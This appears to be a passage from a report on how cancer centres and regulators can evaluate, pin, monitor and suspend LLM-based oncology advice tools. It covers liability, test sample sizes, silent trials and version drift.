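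Exemption from FDA's device rules does not settle questions of liability. The US Department of Health and Human Services has asked the public what new liability issues arise for AI tools that are not medical devices, according to JD Supra.

The EU is making it easier to sue developers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it under certain conditions. The doctor's own liability still depends mainly on national law.

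### Lighter or stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules can point out that doctors have always consulted textbooks and colleagues without FDA approval. Using a tool to find the current NCCN page may be safer than relying on memory, especially for a rural oncologist who treats every type of cancer. Guidelines also change several times a year, and a slow FDA review could leave doctors with an outdated version.

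Cooley criticises FDA's concern about automation bias, noting that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The citation is weak, but the newer trials discussed above support the concern.

Stricter rules would make developers produce evidence that they may have little commercial reason to gather. When STAT investigated Watson in 2017, the law professor Pilar Ossorio argued that "you should have to prove that there's safety and efficacy" before sale. Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer until that August, disagreed, comparing Watson to a parachute, whose value is too obvious to need a randomised trial. But in June he had warned colleagues in an internal presentation that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" and seriously damage the business.

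The parachute comparison fits Watson poorly because most of its advice either matched what doctors would have done anyway or differed in ways that had no immediately visible effect on the patient. The same is true of an LLM's advice. If a model fails to recommend a RAS test, the patient may receive a less effective treatment and die sooner without anyone connecting this to the software.

Rules based on what a tool does, as in FDA's discussion paper, would suit these risks better than rules based on whether it gives a list or a single answer. A search tool that displays the guideline probably doesn't need a clinical trial. If a tool reads the record and chooses drugs, its developer should have to report how often it makes dangerous recommendations when the record is missing a result, even if the tool presents them as a ranked list. For exempt software, FDA currently recommends that developers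 describe their test results to doctors, but it sets no minimum standard for those results.

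## What should a cancer centre test before and after it adopts a tool?

US law sets no minimum score for exempt software, so a cancer centre has to decide for itself what is safe enough. It should first define the tool's task and the worst mistake the tool could plausibly make. It should then test the tool on its own patients' records, run it beside normal care without showing anyone the output, and compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't. The centre should keep monitoring the tool for as long as it is in use. The early steps cost less and put no patients at risk, so the centre can reject a bad tool before it influences anyone's treatment.

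### Ranking uses by risk

"Supporting oncologists" is too vague a task to test. A testable task might be to list the first-line options in the current NCCN guideline for an adult with metastatic colon cancer and flag any missing result that affects the choice. Specialists can then name the worst plausible error and decide how much evidence they want before anyone relies on the tool. The table shows one possible ranking, from lowest risk to highest.

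| Use | Worst plausible error | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a guideline passage | Showing an old edition or a page that does not apply | A test on common and difficult questions |
| Summarising a record | Leaving out a RAS mutation or an earlier severe reaction | A comparison of summaries with full records |
| Listing treatment options | Omitting the best option or a necessary test | Tests on local records and a silent trial |
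| Naming one regimen | Recommending a drug that harms the patient | The same tests and a controlled trial with clinicians |
| Drafting a chemotherapy order | A wrong drug or dose that a busy doctor signs | The same tests and trial, plus a check of every step the agent takes |

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, which covers medicine in general, recommends that hospitals write down which uses they permit. It lists literature searches and drafting noncritical notes as examples of permitted uses, and autonomous treatment planning as an example of a high-risk or prohibited use.

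ASCO makes a similar distinction for its Guidelines Assistant, a chat tool that answers only from ASCO's own guidelines. In The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology*, the society's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, calls it a "guideline discovery tool" and says it is not a clinical decision support tool. It is meant to help a doctor find the right passage, which she then reads and applies herself. But if she asks it which drug to give and acts on the reply without opening the passage, she is using it for decision support, whatever its label. A centre should therefore rank tools by how its staff use them.

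Summaries rank below treatment advice partly because they are easier to check, as Ehsan and colleagues found in radiation oncology. But if a summary leaves out a RAS mutation and the tumour board reads only the summary, the omission could lead to the same harmful prescription as bad treatment advice.

The centre should also compare the tool with the care it already provides. *Dr Chung on Valuing AI Tools and Accounting for Data Uncertainty* (Chung, 2026) argues that a tool's value depends on the care already available. In a remote area without specialists, it may fill a gap much as a phone call to an outside expert would. At an academic centre with many specialists, the same tool could add risk or bias without a clear benefit. A centre should therefore measure its own performance before adopting the tool, for example by counting how many patients with metastatic colorectal cancer start treatment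 without a RAS result.

### Testing on the centre's own records

The centre can first test the tool on past patients. It should use their original records, because models often do worse on these than on summaries that doctors have prepared. Some of the patients should be consecutive cases, to represent the centre's usual mix. The centre should then add patients with rare cancers, advanced disease or incomplete records, since a consecutive sample may include too few of them. Incomplete records matter most, because published studies often exclude them.

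Testers can create more incomplete cases by removing one decisive result from a complete record. If they delete every mention of the RAS test from a patient's file, they know the tool should flag the gap. They can also leave the result only in a scanned letter from another hospital, to see whether the tool finds it.

Before anyone sees the tool's answers, at least two specialists should independently sort the possible treatments for each patient into recommended, acceptable and harmful. They should also agree on which guideline applies. In Mainz, Buhr and colleagues told their models to follow the German guideline first, then ESMO's, and to use NCCN's only as a supplement. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* supplied the guideline edition from the year of each patient's diagnosis. Otherwise, a model that recommended a newer and better drug could be marked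 down for differing from a decision that was correct at the time.

Accuracy is only one of the things to record.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Severe errors of commission and of omission, counted separately | They have different causes, and doctors may catch them at different rates |
| Requests for missing facts, both necessary and unnecessary | A tool that always asks for more tests can delay treatment |
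| Answers to the same case on repeated runs | One dangerous answer in five can disappear in an average |
| Model version, prompt, settings, date and guideline edition | Nobody can repeat the test without them |
| Results by cancer, stage, age and fitness | A good overall score can hide failure in a small group |
| Time that clinicians spend checking | Checking can use up all the time the tool saves |

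### How many cases are enough

Suppose the tool makes no severe errors in 50 cases. This does not mean that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without a severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, the solution is close to 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 50 clean cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3 / 50, or 6%. To exclude a rate above 1%, the centre needs about 300 clean cases. The table also includes results for one and two errors, where the 3 becomes roughly 4.7 and 6.3 respectively.

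| Severe errors | Cases tested | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6% |
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 300 | 2.1% |

A small test can miss a serious problem. If a tool makes a severe error in 2% of cases, a test of 50 cases has a 36% chance of finding none (0.98⁵⁰).

The 300 cases have to come from 300 different patients. Running 50 patients six times each shows how consistent the tool is, but little about how it handles patients with other problems. The rule also applies separately to each group of patients. If only 30 of the 300 patients had a missing biomarker and the tool handled all 30 correctly, its failure rate in that group could still be about 10%. The centre should therefore deliberately add incomplete records and report those results separately, because a sample with extra difficult cases will overstate the error rate for the usual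 mix of patients.

Whether a 1% rate of severe errors is low enough is a clinical judgement. A centre that asked for 2,000 recommendations a year could receive 20 with severe errors, though its doctors would catch some of them. That might be acceptable if the doctors made more such errors without the tool.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool processes current patients' records, but the treating team does not see the output. This shows what the record contains when the doctor needs advice. Old records can't fully replace this step, because a past patient's file may include a pathology report that arrived after the treatment decision, which would give the tool information it would not have had on the day. According to *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive and ovarian health, a silent trial can also test whether the data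 arrive on time and how many alerts the tool would produce.

Evidence from a silent trial accumulates slowly. In their month-long trial of HemaGuide in Heidelberg, Zoller and colleagues could include 64 patients, and at that pace a centre would need almost five months to reach 300. HemaGuide agreed with the board on 31 of 38 patients with lymphoma, 14 of 17 with plasma cell disorders and 8 of 9 with leukaemia. The agreement rate was highest for leukaemia, but with nine patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to almost 100%.

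*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, across all of medicine. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true for the patient. The review found no formal guidelines for conducting them. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review's researchers are now developing some, and one of them, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory. She points out that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

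Before starting a silent trial, a centre needs to settle the ethical question of what to do if the tool detects something the doctors have missed, as gemma-3-12b did with a CT finding in Mainz. Someone outside the treating team should review the output promptly and alert the doctors to any urgent finding, even though the trial is then not completely silent.

### Comparing clinicians with and without the tool

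A tool that names regimens also needs a controlled trial with the clinicians who will use it, because a silent trial can't show what they will do with its advice. Randomised studies have found that doctors ignore much of the good advice and accept some of the bad. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models*, a study of hip replacement, recommends comparing clinicians' accuracy, time and harm with and without the model, and keeping the model version fixed during the study.

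The centre could begin with simulated patients, because researchers can then plant errors in the tool's advice, such as an invented RAS result, and count how many the doctors catch. Planting errors would be unethical in real care. A second trial, with real patients, could randomise clinics or weeks rather than individual patients. If an oncologist used the tool for only some of her patients, she might apply what she learned from it to the others, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

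The choice of outcome largely determines the size of the trial. Suppose 80% of patients now have complete biomarker results before treatment, and the centre hopes the tool will raise this to 90%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting this improvement needs about 200 patients in each group. A trial to detect a fall in severe errors from 2% to 1% needs about 2,300 in each. Randomising clinics or weeks instead of individual patients would raise both numbers. One centre can therefore test whether the tool improves a common step in care, but several centres would need to work together to show that it prevents rare severe errors or lengthens survival.

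### Why an update calls for a new test

A newer model can do worse than its predecessor on the task that matters to a centre. On the NCCN guideline items in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, scored 23.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026, scored 15.8%.

| Question type | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel options | 32.2% | 21.3% |
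| Missing information | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| Unresolved evidence | 29.0% | 14.5% |
| Handoff | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| Upstream routing | 0.9% | 10.0% |
| All guideline items | 23.0% | 15.8% |

The newer model was better at moving patients between pathways, but it still failed at least nine times in ten. It was worse at the three tasks that usually required it to ask for more information. Its unsafe and premature commitments more than tripled. Strict marking alone probably does not explain the increase, because the program marked both versions by the same rules.

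A hospital whose software switched automatically from the old version to the new one would have received more answers that went ahead despite a missing result. The hospital could not have learned this from a general claim that the new model was more capable, or from the Korean insurance study, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most careful of the six models. The centre therefore has to repeat its own test on its own task.

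An update can also improve a model on one task but not on another. GLM-5.1 scored almost the same as GLM-5 on the guideline items (32.5% versus 32.2%) but much higher on the colorectal case reports (33.8% versus 20.7%).

A developer can change a model's behaviour substantially without renaming it. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (Yost, Callas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within four months in 2023. The study does not measure how good a model's cancer advice is today.

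### Fixing a version

To prevent such surprises, a centre can "pin" the version it has tested, so that the model stays the same until the centre chooses to change it. Developers often offer dated versions through an application programming interface (API), whereas the model behind a consumer chatbot can change without notice. A centre can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, as the hospital in Mainz did. The centre then controls every update but may have to accept a weaker model.

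A centre that buys a finished tool relies on its contract with the vendor to control changes to the tool. The Community Oncology Alliance, which represents independent US cancer practices, published a guide in June 2026 that covers vendors, contract terms and pilot programmes (Caffrey, 2026, *COA Offers Playbook to Help Community Oncology Practices Navigate AI Partnerships*). A sensible contract would require the vendor to tell the centre about any change to the model or prompt, keep the old version running while the centre retests the tool, and let the centre go back to the old version.

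Even if a centre pins the model to one version, a new guideline edition, a different prompt or a change in the hospital's record system can alter the tool's advice. The centre also can't keep that version for ever, because the developer will eventually withdraw it and better ones will appear.

For retests, the centre should keep a locked set of cases that the developer has never seen. It can run the old and new versions on the same patients and have specialists review every case where the answers differ in substance. A new version that corrects 20 errors and introduces 5 makes fewer errors overall, but one of the 5 could kill a patient. The centre should also add new cases regularly, since the old ones will not contain new drugs. When NCCN publishes a new edition, Zhang and colleagues' software can generate a new set of guideline questions in a single run. An LLM does part of that work, so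 an oncologist would still have to check the questions.

### Monitoring and suspending use

After launch, the centre should review a random sample of outputs, including those that doctors accepted without comment, as well as doctors' error reports. The centre can also send the tool the same few invented patients every week to check whether its answers have changed, for example whether it now recommends panitumumab for a woman with metastatic colon cancer and no RAS result.

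*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required data are unavailable or its performance falls outside limits set in advance. For a cancer tool, staff should stop using the affected function if:

- the connection to laboratory or pathology results fails
- the vendor changes the model without notice
- the guideline index is out of date for a treatment that has changed
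- the tool recommends a drug that the patient's record clearly rules out
- severe errors in the reviewed sample exceed the agreed limit.

Suppose the centre accepts severe errors in 1% of outputs, reviews 50 outputs a month, and suspends the tool if it finds three or more severe errors. If the rate stayed at 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm only about once in 70 months. But if the rate rose to 5%, a monthly review would miss the change more than half the time. The centre should also keep a running total over several months and investigate every severe error, even when it finds fewer than three in a month.

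The centre also needs to be able to suspend the tool in practice. Doctors need another way to find the guideline, and someone needs the authority to switch the tool off at night or on a weekend. There is little evidence on how well hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after launch, found few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in practice.

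### What professional guidance asks for

*ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), known as ELCAP, comes closest to these steps. Twenty experts agreed on the guidance, which divides tools into those for patients, those for clinicians and those that work in the background of a hospital's systems. In its announcement, ESMO (2025) says clinicians' tools should have formal validation, transparent limitations and clear human accountability. It says background tools should be tested before launch, monitored continuously and validated again when processes or data sources change. An agent inside the patient record might need both sets of safeguards, but ESMO leaves tools that act on their own to future guidance.

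ASCO's principles, published in 2024 and updated in 2025, are more general and don't specify how many cases a centre should test. They call for transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and human contact, and for telling patients and clinicians when AI is used in care.

Other documents cover how researchers should report a study. TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for studies that develop or test LLMs, including their prompts and settings. CHART covers studies of chatbots, and MI-CLEAR-LLM covers studies of LLMs' accuracy. DECIDE-AI covers studies in which clinicians first use a tool on a small scale, including its safety, its effect on workflow and how people respond to its advice. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of clinical trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results.

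These standards help a centre judge a vendor's evidence, but a tool can be dangerous even if its report is complete. Yost and colleagues cite an analysis of LLM studies in radiology in which 43.0% provided the full prompts and only 21.5% gave both the model version and the date of access. They want journals to reject papers that omit such details, and they recommend an audit for invented facts after every vendor update. They acknowledge that nobody has clearly defined how much a tool's performance or setting must change before a hospital has to validate it again, so for now a centre will have to choose its own limits.

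### The cost of testing

A serious objection to full evaluation is that it could take more than a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Meanwhile, staff use chatbots anyway. *The AI That's Already Here*, from the Association of Cancer Care Centers, reports that 55% of 168 US cancer-care workers surveyed in 2025 used AI tools that their organisations had not approved. Among the 90 who were closely involved with AI at work, only 42% said their organisation formally reviewed tools before clinical use. One programme leader warned that "rigid committees and review processes can stifle and slow innovation".

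Testing does take a lot of specialists' time. If two oncologists each spent 46 minutes on a case, as those in the *CancerGUIDE* study did, they would need about 460 hours between them to prepare answers for 300 patients. McInerney, Hall and Cresswell argue in an editorial for an ESMO journal that the use of LLMs in oncology depends mainly on whether strained health systems can assess, validate and sustain them. Delaying adoption can also harm patients, particularly where no specialist is available.

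Most of the work comes at the start. Ehsan and colleagues spent more than 30 hours designing measures for four tasks, and could reuse them six months later. Once a centre has its 300 cases and their answers, running a new model on them takes little work, and specialists can concentrate on the answers that have changed. Several hospitals could share the work if privacy rules allowed, with each adding a smaller set of local cases. Professional societies could also help. The oncologist Matthew Kurian wants ASCO and NCCN to require prospective validation before anyone integrates AI tools into care (Nunnery, 2026, *Oncology's AI Adoption Hinges on Weighing Benefits vs Risks and Confronting Limitations*).

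Unapproved use is a reason to act quickly, but it does not show that the tools are safe. Many of the people surveyed used AI for emails and scheduling, which need little testing. A centre can immediately publish a short list of approved tools, permitted uses, and information that staff must never enter. It can approve a guideline search tool after a few weeks of tests while it continues to evaluate a tool that suggests specific regimens. A small hospital that can't run a trial could limit its tool to guideline searches, test it on 50 of its own cases, and wait for results from larger centres before letting it recommend chemotherapy.
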